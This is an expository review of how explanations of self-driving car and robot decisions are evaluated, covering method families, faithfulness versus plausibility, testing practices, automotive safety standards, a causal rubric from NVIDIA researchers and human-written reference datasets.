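# How explanations of self-driving and robot decisions are evaluated, and what safety assurance still lacks

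## What explanations of self-driving cars and robots are, and how they can be tested

An explanation of a self-driving car or a robot is any output meant to tell a person why the machine acted as it did. It can be a heat map, which marks the influential regions of the camera image; a ranking of the inputs that counted most; a graph of causes and effects; or a written reason such as "slowing for the cyclist ahead". The field that develops these outputs, called explainable AI, grew as deep neural networks spread. These networks compute their outputs from inputs using millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons.

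Part of the demand for explanations comes from the limits of testing. Nobody can list every situation in which a car might fail, so engineers and regulators look for other reasons to be confident in it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes the usual fallback, which is to have the system explain its reasoning so that people can check whether it is sound. This only works if the stated reasoning is what produced the behaviour, which someone has to establish separately.

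### The parts of a driving system

Engineers commonly divide the work of an automated vehicle into perception, planning and prediction, and control, as Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues do in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of 84 publications. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a description of the scene, including the car's own position. Prediction estimates where other road users are heading. Planning then picks the route, chooses a manoeuvre such as changing lane or giving way, and computes a path that is comfortable, physically possible and free of collisions. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A warehouse or household robot performs much the same tasks, and its control stage moves an arm or a set of wheels.

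In a modular system, each of these jobs has its own software, and engineers define what passes from one module to the next. If the car drives too close to a cyclist, an engineer can open the list of detected objects, see that the cyclist is missing, and know that perception failed. An end-to-end system replaces the chain of modules with one neural network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned motion, though control often stays separate. Training can then tune everything at once towards good driving. However, the list of detected objects may not exist, and Kuznietsov and colleagues judge such networks much harder to interpret and their safety harder to ensure.

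A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single network that takes in camera images and text and outputs motion. It builds on a vision-language model, which has learned to answer questions about images, and adds motion as another output. Some VLAs also write a few words of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before or alongside the motion. This idea comes from language models, where writing out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") often improves the final answer.

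The chip maker NVIDIA described one such system in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model receives images from several cameras at several moments, a record of the car's own recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. It handles all of this as one sequence,

[camera images, own motion, reason, trajectory],

and each element depends on all the elements before it. The trajectory is a path of 64 future points at 10 Hz, that is, ten points per second, so it reaches a little over six seconds ahead. Each point has two position coordinates and a heading. Internally the network represents the path as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, from which a simple model of vehicle motion yields the points. A separate decoder generates the final path, because spelling out coordinates as text would be slow and would ignore the geometry of a moving car. NVIDIA tested sizes from 0.5 to 7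 billion parameters, and measured 99 milliseconds from input to output in road tests.

NVIDIA calls its form of reasoning trace a "Chain of Causation". Its engineers had found three faults in earlier datasets of driving explanations. Some explanations were vague, advising only caution. Some named superficial causes such as sunny weather. Others cited events that happened after the driver's decision, because the annotators had seen the whole video clip. NVIDIA's new dataset, labelled partly automatically and partly by human annotators, ties each driving decision to evidence visible up to that moment. After training on these examples, the model went through reinforcement learning, in which a large reasoning model graded its traces and the model was also rewarded when trace and path agreed.

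By NVIDIA's own measurements, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only a trajectory. In simulations where the surroundings respond to the car, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Reinforcement learning raised the quality of its reasoning, as judged by another model, by 45%, and the consistency between its reasoning and actions by 37%. The consistency figure doesn't show whether the reasoning influenced the actions. If a trace reads "stop for the red light" and the path then stops, the two are consistent even if the text had no effect on the path. The text could have an effect, since the path depends on everything earlier in the sequence, but that includes the images, which could also lead the model to plan the stop.

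### Who wants an explanation

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts the recipients of explanations into end users, technical groups, and regulators together with insurers. A developer who wants to know why the detector missed a van will accept, and probably prefer, a technical answer. An assessor who audits or certifies the vehicle needs information that holds beyond a single scene. A passenger mostly wants to know whether an odd manoeuvre is cause for alarm. For passengers, the stated aim is usually trust calibration, meaning that a person relies on the system about as much as its reliability warrants.

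Operators have less time than any of these. At Level 3 on the automation scale of the engineering society SAE, the person behind the wheel may do something else while the car drives. That person must be ready to take over if the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for, so any explanation they get has to be short.

The investigator's case is known as the Molly problem, which the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, proposed and Omeiza and colleagues describe. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving vehicle with nobody inside hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. The best clues to the cause may be what the vehicle observed and which road rules and signs it acted on. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) separates explanations given during the action or shortly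 after it from forensic ones, which may take long analysis. A forensic explanation can be slow and complicated, but it must be accurate about what happened.

### Five families of method

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 and sorted the methods they found into five families.

Interpretable design means the working system is itself simple enough to follow. Chaghazardi and colleagues built a traffic-sign classifier that first extracts features such as colour and shape, then learns logical rules over them. A person can read the rule it used to classify a sign as a stop sign. The classifier also held up better than other leading methods against adversarial attacks, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool it. Such methods need a lot of expert knowledge, though, and rules are easier to write for a traffic sign than for a crowded junction.

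A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates an opaque system without changing it. Ponn and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict a camera-based object detector's detection score from facts about the surroundings. They then computed Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. These values directly describe the forest, so they indicate which conditions help or hurt the detector only as far as the forest imitates it well. SHAP, the best-known method for scoring inputs, is also based on Shapley values, and Kuznietsov and colleagues add that it can give results inconsistent with those of other such methods.

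In interpretable monitoring, an understandable component checks an opaque one while the car drives. Hacker and colleagues built such a monitor for traffic-sign recognition. It covers parts of the image in turn and records how the network's answer changes, which produces a heat map. It then measures the distance between this map and a stored map for the same category of sign. If the network reports a speed limit but relied on the corner of a billboard, the distance will be large, which gives grounds for an alarm. These checks use computing power that the driving system may need.

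Auxiliary explanations are by-products of the system's own computation. They include heat maps and attention weights, the numbers inside a network that set how strongly it draws on each part of its input. Kim and colleagues produced explanations as text. They collected driving videos with human-written descriptions and reasons, trained one network to drive and another to write reasons, and aligned the attention of the two so that the text would depend on what the driving network used. The reasoning trace of a vision-language-action (VLA) model also fits this definition, although generative methods, including models that combine sensing, control and language, were not prominent in the publications that Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed.

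The last family, interpretable validation, is used before the vehicle goes into service. It generates dangerous behaviour by other road users in a form that people can read. Corso and Kochenderfer generated likely failures of an automated vehicle using signal temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the gap to the car ahead falls below two metres within three seconds". An engineer can see at once what went wrong in a scenario described this way. Only five publications in the review used interpretable validation.

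Researchers have studied explanations for camera-based perception far more than for lidar, and explanations for control the least. For end-to-end networks, which are the hardest systems to inspect, most methods give auxiliary explanations. The reviewers judge that these usually reveal too little about the decision to improve safety or trustworthiness.

### Plausible and faithful

A car slows before a crossing and displays "slowing for the pedestrian at the kerb". The passenger sees the pedestrian and is satisfied. Engineers later rerun the recorded scene with the pedestrian edited out, and the car slows exactly as before. When they put the pedestrian back and erase the brake lights of the van ahead, the car keeps its speed. The explanation was plausible, because it looked right to a person, but not faithful, because it did not reflect what determined the decision. The same car might not slow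 for a pedestrian on a street with no van ahead.

An explanation can also seem absurd and be true. If a network has wrongly learned to brake for the shadows of bridges, a heat map that marks the shadow might be an accurate explanation, even though people will find it absurd. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) call agreement with people's expectations coherence and faithfulness to the model correctness, and treat the two as separate things to measure. They note that when an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie in the model or in the method that produced the explanation, and closer inspection of the explanation will not show which. An explanation that looks right is no more reliable. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector,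 a simple filter that outlines objects and has no connection with the network. A viewer can easily mistake the outline of an object for the reason behind the network's answer.

Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that attention weights can also give a plausible but unfaithful account, and that passengers may then rely on the car too much or too little.

Not everyone agrees that explanations have to be faithful in this sense. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, includes a talk by Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI. Clark takes an explanation to be a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not describe how the machine reached it. This may be enough for a passenger, since a sound argument for braking shows that braking was right. It is less useful to an investigator trying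 to find out what happened inside the vehicle, or to an assessor who has to use results from tested scenes to judge untested ones. If the pedestrian did not influence the car's decision to slow down, a good argument for slowing down near pedestrians gives no grounds to expect the car to do so next time.

### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a classification of tests that much of the later literature uses. The top level is application-grounded evaluation, in which the people who would use the explanation do their real task with it. For a driving system, this could mean that safety engineers look for real faults in a detector, some with heat maps and some without, while the experimenter counts the faults they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such experiments to include a demanding baseline, which is how much people are helped by explanations that other people write.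 Success is strong evidence for an explanation because the experiment measures whether it helps with its intended task. These experiments are expensive, and experts are hard to recruit.

Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict from an explanation what the model will do, or state what would have to change for the model to do something else. These tasks measure different things. Choosing between two explanations measures their appeal. If participants can use an explanation to predict whether the car will brake, they have learned something true about the car, at least for scenes like those in the experiment.

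Functionally-grounded evaluation uses computation instead of human participants. A researcher can delete inputs one by one, in the order the explanation ranks them, and record how quickly the output changes. Researchers can also scramble the network's internal numbers. If the heat map stays the same, it never depended on what the network had learned. Nauta and colleagues stress that this check can only expose a bad explanation, since a heat map that does change may still be wrong. For explanations that form part of the model, they describe altering the explanation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. They have attention weights in mind, but the same test can be applied to a written reasoning trace.

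Computational tests can measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, even though they involve no participants. One of the most common compares an explanation with what experts would expect, for example by measuring how far a heat map overlaps the pedestrian whom an annotator has outlined. Some researchers whom Nauta and colleagues cite argue that studies with people are biased against methods that follow the network more closely, because participants favour simple explanations close to their expectations.

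The order of testing is also open to dispute. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that computational measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question. The Dagstuhl participants would check that an explanation is technically correct before spending effort on users. These positions conflict less than they seem, because they concern different measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example is sparsity, the use of few inputs, which stands in for "easy to understand", and only people can confirm that it does. The Dagstuhl participants' check is whether an explanation matches the network, which has to be tested against the network itself.

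### How often anyone tests

Nauta and colleagues found 312 papers that introduced a new method of explanation at twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples, possibly hand-picked, that looked reasonable. Another measure of the same papers showed that 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall. Even the quantitative work was often narrow. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, but 73 papers measured only one, often coherence, or plausibility.

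The figures cover explainable AI in general and stop at 2020. Over the later years of the sample, papers relied less on anecdotes alone and used quantitative evaluation slightly more, while the share of papers with a user study stayed around 20%.

The tables in Kuznietsov and colleagues' review show a similar picture for driving. They cover every family except validation and mark a user study for seven papers, three on interpretable design and four on surrogate models. They mark none for monitoring or auxiliary explanations, though the review's text mentions one human evaluation of auxiliary explanations. It found explanations that mark whole objects more persuasive than ones that mark pixels, but persuasiveness is again a measure of plausibility. The reviewers call the evaluation of auxiliary methods "usually cursory" and criticize it for hard-to-interpret numbers and a lack of qualitative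 insight. For one network that predicts risk from road scenes, the only support for its value as an explanation was a single interesting example.

One reason for the neglect is that researchers have not agreed on a test. At Dagstuhl, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented early results from a review of 160 publications. He had found nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explanations, many of which overlapped or were the same property under another name. Simone Stumpf, one of the organisers, observed that many studies do not involve people. The seminar set out to produce experiment designs that others could reuse. Its participants named three obstacles: choosing what to assess while balancing technical rigour against users' needs, measuring it consistently, and fitting both the choice and the measures to the particular use.

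They define fidelity, their term for faithfulness, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's decision-making process, and they concede that how to measure it depends on the task and the type of explanation. They also distinguish what users believe they understand from what they actually understand, and recommend measuring both. A passenger who feels well informed but mispredicts the car is worse off than one who knows they don't understand it, yet the first would score higher on a satisfaction questionnaire.

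Little had changed a year later, when Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies for systems that explain their own behaviour as they run, with autonomous traffic among the main areas of application. Twenty-four met their definition, which is stricter than most and excludes explanations that only rank inputs. Most of these were concepts or early prototypes. The reviewers found no common standard for evaluating explanations, and researchers chose whatever measure seemed sensible for their own case. Among the 24, they found no work on robustness, which is whether an explanation stays stable when its input changes slightly.

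## What safety standards require of an explanation

Researchers can choose whatever measure suits their explanation, but a manufacturer seeking approval for a vehicle has to convince an assessor. Manufacturers usually do this with a safety case, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as "this car can drive in this town without unreasonable risk to pedestrians". Engineers split that claim into narrower ones until each can be supported by a piece of evidence, such as the pedestrian detector's miss rate at crossings after dark.

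Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links goals, strategies and evidence. A newer framework, Assurance 2.0, adds defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. Developers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Suppose a safety case uses heat maps to support the claim that a detector responds to pedestrians and not to the stripes of the crossing. One defeater would be that the heat maps outline pedestrians regardless of what the detector responded to. To refute it, the developers would have to test whether the heat maps are accurate.

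Engineers can draw the diagram without raising that doubt. Chen and colleagues point out that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. Any firm requirement on an explanation would have to come from the standards.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software bug. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes its procedure, which is shared with the more general standard it derives from. Engineers identify situations that could injure or kill people and assess the risk of each. For the most dangerous ones they must take further steps against systematic errors, and for random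 faults they must show that the probability of failure stays below a limit. An independent body then checks that they have complied. The procedure was developed for software that people write and can read, so there is little need for a separate explanation of what the software did.

A neural network can miss a pedestrian in a wheelchair even though every component works as designed. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such hazards, which come from the limits of perception, decision-making or the specification. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or fog, that activate a weakness in the system and can lead to a hazard.

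According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 also recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts (accidental features of the data). Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion in their tests, but the result is useful only if the explanation is faithful.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to artificial intelligence in series-production road vehicles. It includes a causal model of how an AI system goes wrong. A triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which produces an AI error that can spread through the rest of the system. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes this core of the model from clause 6.7.1. Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require developers to identify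 these errors, faults and insufficiencies in a safety analysis.

According to Priyadershi and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 also treats explainability as a safety-related property, in Annex D. That annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but is not binding. An August 2024 ISO draft also listed "attention or saliency maps" (heat maps) among the safety measures for training, again in an informative annex. ISO says that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. A developer therefore cannot look up which explanation to supply. The text may change, since ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

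In *2.8 Explainability*, part of the University of York's practical guidance on autonomous systems, Omeiza and Kunze summarize UL 4600 as a safety-case approach for autonomous products, particularly self-driving cars. They list it with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 among the standards that matter to developers, regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. They also suggest basing new standards on explainability on existing ones, which implies that they found little on the subject in the existing standards.

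The AMLAS guidance also comes from York. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) offer reusable patterns for safety cases and a six-stage process, from scoping to deployment, for producing the evidence they need. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that the process produces 34 separate items of evidence.

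According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. If so, a developer may use explanations as supporting evidence, but AMLAS doesn't require the model to provide any. AMLAS is also written for models that learn offline from labelled examples, whereas NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 partly by reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues say that AMLAS focuses on assurance during development and relies on manual work.

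### What applies to robots

Robots come under more general rules. In the European Union, the Machinery Directive sets minimum health and safety requirements, and harmonized standards supply the detail. For electronic systems with a safety function, Fresz and colleagues name IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, or one of its industry-specific versions. The maker of a warehouse robot would therefore find hazards, assess risks and limit failure rates. As Fresz and colleagues describe these steps, none involves finding out why the robot made a particular decision.

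Some guidance on learned systems also applies to robots. UL 4600 covers autonomous products in general, and Hawkins and colleagues intend theirs for healthcare and manufacturing as well as cars. ISO also refers to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety functions that isn't specific to any industry. ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles, so its cause-and-effect chain may be a useful model for analysing a robot arm but isn't required.

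### Pearl's three levels

Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, tried to establish what the standards require of an explanation. They rely on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of questions about cause and effect.

An association question concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as how often a car's planned path goes badly wrong in rainy scenes. The answer is written as P(Y | X = x), the probability of outcome Y among cases where X happens to have the value x. A driving log is enough to estimate it.

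Questions of intervention ask what would happen if someone set X to a value. Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(X = x)), and the two quantities can be very different. Suppose the path goes wrong in 12% of rainy scenes and 6% of dry ones, so that rain looks dangerous. Suppose also that 80% of the rainy scenes come from night drives, against 20% of the dry scenes, and that the path goes wrong in 14% of night scenes and 4% of day scenes, with or without rain. Darkness alone then accounts for both figures:

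rain: 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 4% = 12%

dry: 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 4% = 6%

An engineer who improved the car's handling of rain would gain nothing. Darkness is a confounder here, a third factor that goes along with the supposed cause and also affects the outcome. To remove its influence, the engineer calculates the failure rate separately for each value z of the confounder Z and weights the results by how common each value is overall:

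P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over all z

If half of all scenes are at night, this gives 9% for rain and 9% for dry weather, so rain has no effect. The calculation is right only if Z includes every confounder, and no one can tell from the log whether it does.

Counterfactual questions concern a single case, such as whether a car that swerved on a wet night would still have swerved if that same night had been dry and everything else unchanged. Records of other nights can't answer this question. Answering it requires a model of the mechanism, such as a structural causal model, which is a graph of directed links with rules for computing the effect of changing a variable. If the graph and its rules are correct, a structural causal model can answer questions at all three levels.

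SHAP gives a ranked list of inputs. For a failure at a crossing the list might read "speed, curvature of the path, darkness". A safety analysis under ISO/PAS 8800 is looking for something more like this:

darkness → missed pedestrian → path through the crossing → collision

The ranked list does not show which factors caused which. It leaves unclear whether darkness acted through the curvature of the path or separately from it, and it can rank a late symptom above the condition that started the problem. Computing the scores more accurately would not supply this causal information.

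### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues built their rubric from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, using the last mainly for its lifecycle. UL 4600 is not among their sources. They looked for clauses that explicitly or implicitly call for explanatory evidence and turned them into 19 criteria across seven stages of a system's life: four for hazard identification, two for safety requirements, three for data management, one for model development, two for verification, three for runtime monitoring and four for incident investigation.

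The criteria for hazard identification are a directed cause-and-effect chain (H1), a quantified effect size (H2), control of confounding (H3) and a list of triggering conditions (H4). At runtime, the method has to produce a signal quickly enough to be useful, detect anomalies and keep a safety indicator up to date. For incident investigation, the output has to locate the fault, separate the root cause from its symptoms, classify the trigger as known or unknown, and help update the safety case. The data criteria concern gaps in the dataset, whether it is complete and representative, and whether developers can trace each data requirement to a known trigger or weakness.

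They then scored six methods against each criterion. Two are causal methods, structural causal models and causal tracing, which follows a cause through to its effect. The other four are SHAP; GradCAM, which makes heat maps from a network's internal gradients; counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed input that would have altered the outcome; and "chain of causation" reasoning traces. A method satisfies a criterion if its type of output always contains what the criterion requires, scores "partial" if the output implies this without guaranteeing it, and "fails" if the output cannot contain it. On H1, structural causal models satisfy the criterion because their links have directions by definition. Counterfactual explanations score "partial" because they show one path at a time, and SHAP fails.

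| Method | Satisfies | Partial | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For the comparison by stage, "satisfies" earns two points, "partial" one and "fails" none. A stage with n criteria is therefore worth at most 2n points, and the gap is

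Δ = (best score of a causal method − best score of any other method) / 2n

Hazard identification has four criteria (n = 4). The structural causal model satisfies all of them and gets 8 points, while the next best method, counterfactual explanations, gets 3. The gap is (8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%. The same calculation gives 50% for both incident investigation (8 points against 4) and data management (6 against 3).

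Priyadershi and colleagues call a stage "causal-necessary" if its gap is at least 30%, and only these three qualify. The best causal and non-causal methods tie at safety requirements, verification and runtime monitoring, and the reasoning trace scores higher at model development. The same three stages would qualify under any threshold above zero and up to 50%. Their gaps also stay above 30% if any single score changes by one step.

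The paper contrasts this with current practice. Priyadershi and colleagues examined two surveys of explainable driving systems, one by Kuznietsov and colleagues and the other by Atakishiyev and colleagues, and found no structural causal models or causal tracing at any stage. SHAP, GradCAM and attention methods dominated model development and verification. The team inferred this from the surveys' categories and did not reread the underlying papers. Kuznietsov and colleagues ran their search in September 2023, so their review does not cover any later uptake of causal methods.

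### How well the rubric holds up

The four NVIDIA employees both wrote the criteria and scored the methods. They propose to have two or three outside raters score the methods blind, and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters dispute. The results do not obviously favor their employer, whose own format for reasoning traces, "chain of causation," fully satisfies only three criteria.

The paper's interpretation of "causal" affects the scores more. When a standard requires a cause-and-effect analysis, the paper interprets this as requiring evidence about interventions in Pearl's sense. An engineer might interpret the same clause as requiring a well-reasoned account of what went wrong, and the paper acknowledges that other interpretations would favour causal methods less. It identifies five of the 19 criteria as its own formalizations of what the clauses imply: H2, H3, the separation of root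 cause from symptom, and two of the three data criteria.

Of the three stages, data management is the most sensitive to how the standards are read. No non-causal method fully satisfies any of its three criteria, so the best one, with 3 points, must be "partial" on all of them. If an assessor read the standards more loosely and upgraded that method on the two interpretive criteria, it would have 5 points. The gap would then drop to (6 − 5) / 6, or about 17%, and the stage would no longer qualify. Upgrading counterfactual explanations on H2 and H3 in the same way would leave a gap of at most 37.5% at hazard identification. Changing one score at a time is therefore a weak test of robustness when several scores depend on the same reading of the standards.

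The hazard stage also has a problem with its sources. ISO places hazard and risk analysis outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves them to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Yet the paper derives H1 from ISO/PAS 8800 and the scoping stage of AMLAS, and H3 from ISO/PAS 8800 alone. The clauses it cites belong to the safety analysis of the AI system, in which engineers examine how AI errors arise and spread. The demand for a chain may be genuine, but it comes from that analysis rather than from hazard analysis.

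The requirement also applies to the safety analysis as a whole. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a worked example of STPA, a method in which analysts identify unsafe control actions and then the scenarios that could cause them. Analysts can build this causal chain by reasoning about the system, and an explanation method might contribute a single link, such as the finding that darkness raises the miss rate. The rubric, however, requires the output of one method to contain the whole chain.

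The line between causal and non-causal methods is less clear than it appears in the rubric. When an engineer erases a pedestrian from an image and runs the network again, this is an intervention on the network, and no confounder can have produced the change because the engineer chose it. Counterfactual explanations use this kind of change, as do methods that cover parts of an image in turn. What SHAP scores measure depends on how the calculation fills in an input that it treats as absent. The scores reflect interventions on the model if it inserts a typical value regardless of the other inputs, but they also reflect associations in the data if it infers a likely value from those inputs.

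However, intervening on the network doesn't reproduce everything that would happen on the road. Real fog hides the pedestrian from the camera and also makes other drivers slow down, whereas fog painted onto a recording only hides the pedestrian. Such experiments can measure how strongly fog affects the network's output, but not how often fog leads to a collision. They also don't show the steps in between unless the engineer intervenes on the network's intermediate results too. The objection therefore weakens the rubric's verdicts on the size of effects and on root causes, but not the one on directed chains.

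Priyadershi and colleagues concede that an output of an admissible type may still be wrong. A causal graph with false arrows scores "satisfies" on H1 just as a correct one does. In their experiment on 1,996 driving clips, the graph they fitted missed four of seven kinds of image disturbance, while a plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips detected all seven. They accept that a non-causal method can then be the better screening tool, provided the safety case does not present it as the main causal evidence. The rubric can stop an engineer from offering a ranking where a clause calls for a causal chain, but experiments are needed to establish whether a given chain is true.

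### What assessors and engineers expect

The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed also thought the difficulty was knowing whether an explanation is correct. All 15, interviewed from January to March 2024, knew both certification and explainable AI. The interviewers recruited them through their own networks, and all lived in or came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, so the results reflect the views of a small professional circle.

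The interviewed experts disagreed about how much explanations would matter in certification. Some expected them to matter little, either because regulators have other tools, such as performance thresholds, or because the methods cannot be robust or comprehensive enough for complex applications. Others, including many who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent dangerous defects and that explanations had helped them find defects early. Even this group saw explanations as a small part of the evidence, alongside testing and formal verification. Nearly all the interviewees agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

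Two of them described a gap in the certification process. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard but assume the evidence is correct. Explanations can be incorrect even if everyone is honest, because the method may misrepresent what the network did. A dishonest manufacturer could also use published attacks to make established methods produce almost any explanation. Fresz and colleagues ask who should then be responsible for the evidence. Manufacturers can hardly guarantee that it is correct with current methods, and certifiers would need expertise in explainable AI to examine how it was produced.

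Another interviewee said testers of ordinary software assume that one example can stand for a whole class of similar cases, and that a competent programmer does not produce errors that look random. Neither assumption holds for a neural network. The network may treat two scenes quite differently even if they look alike to a person, so passing a test on one is weak evidence that it would pass on the other. An explanation could help by showing which scenes the network treats alike, but only if it is faithful. Otherwise, the assessor would group the wrong scenes together.

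Engineers often choose an explanation method because it is convenient. Interviewees said SHAP is common because it is free and easy to apply, although they knew the criticisms and doubted its reliability. They also mentioned methods that gave different results when repeated, and cases where two methods gave different explanations of the same decision. This supports Priyadershi and colleagues' complaint that engineers choose methods by popularity. However, an unstable method would still be unstable even if its type of output matched the clause better.

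Medicine has a similar difficulty. Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, observe that established assurance methods are hard to apply to machine learning because there is no clear, predefined specification to check the system against. The model is also opaque, so people cannot inspect what it has learned. A pedestrian detector has both problems, since nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like or inspect what the detector has learned to look for.

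The York programme that developed AMLAS also funded a project at Oxford that treats explanation as central to assurance. In *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)*, Gadd, De Martini and colleagues (2020) imagine a car that slows down in heavy rain and switches from camera to radar to work out its position. The driver learns that the car slowed because of the rain and the slippery surface, while an auditor learns that the camera's localisation performance fell by 5%, so the car switched to radar. Gadd and colleagues call such explanations causal in the everyday sense of giving a reason, and they don't estimate what would have happened in dry weather. They leave open how to evaluate explanations.

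According to Omeiza and Kunze's guidance, driving researchers have relied mainly on user studies, which mostly test how people receive an explanation. They have therefore focused less on faithfulness, which an assessor most needs to know about, than on how explanations affect passengers.

### Criteria for judging the evidence

The standards and the researchers' accounts together yield five criteria for judging experiments on explanations:

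- Faithfulness: whether the explanation reflects what actually determined the decision. Researchers formulated this criterion, though the check for artefacts in ISO 21448 is pointless without it.
- Robustness: whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly or the method runs again. AMLAS requires robustness of the model, and researchers have extended the idea to explanations.
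- Coverage of failures: how many of the conditions that make the system fail the explanation can reveal. This comes from the standards, mainly from the search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448 and the safety analysis in ISO/PAS 8800.
- Causal content: whether the explanation connects a condition to its effect, with the steps between them and the size of the effect. ISO/PAS 8800 supplies the chain. The demand that each link hold under intervention is Priyadershi and colleagues' interpretation.
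- Usefulness: whether the person who acts on the explanation does better with it than without it. This comes from researchers, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, and from the practitioners whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed. Priyadershi and colleagues set out eleven of their criteria in a table, and none of them mentions whether anyone can understand the output.

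## Comparing explanations with ones written by people

To score a driving model's written explanations automatically, researchers usually measure how closely the text agrees with a reference, which is a reason that a person wrote or selected for the same scene. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on what that person could know about the decision.

### Where the references come from

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built the BDD-X dataset by collecting reference explanations for 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, each about 40 seconds long. Workers who knew US driving rules wrote the explanations through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker watched a video in the role of a driving instructor and typed what the driver did in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and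 why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). Workers could rewind and fast-forward the video, so they could see what happened after each decision.

The workers who wrote the reference explanations could not ask the driver, so Kim and colleagues call these explanations post-hoc rationalizations, meaning justifications that an observer supplies afterwards. Researchers use these explanations of a human driver to score a neural network, which may brake in the same place for a different reason. Kim and colleagues say that nobody can currently obtain a true human reference for what the network computed.

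Two workers annotated each of 998 videos, which shows roughly how much people agree. In 165 intervals where both described the action in identical words, their reasons scored 201 against each other on CIDEr, a measure of word overlap. A reason taken from a different video with the same action scored 137. Knowing only the manoeuvre is therefore enough to reach about two-thirds of the score between two people.

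Xu and colleagues replaced free text with a fixed list of reasons in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Their dataset, BDD-OIA, consists of crowded street scenes. Annotators marked every manoeuvre the car could make, not just the one the driver chose, and selected reasons from 21 classes. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) reproduces part of the list, which includes "traffic light is green" and "solid line on the left". These labels describe what a scene permits rather than why the driver acted, so the annotators did not need to know the driver's reasons.

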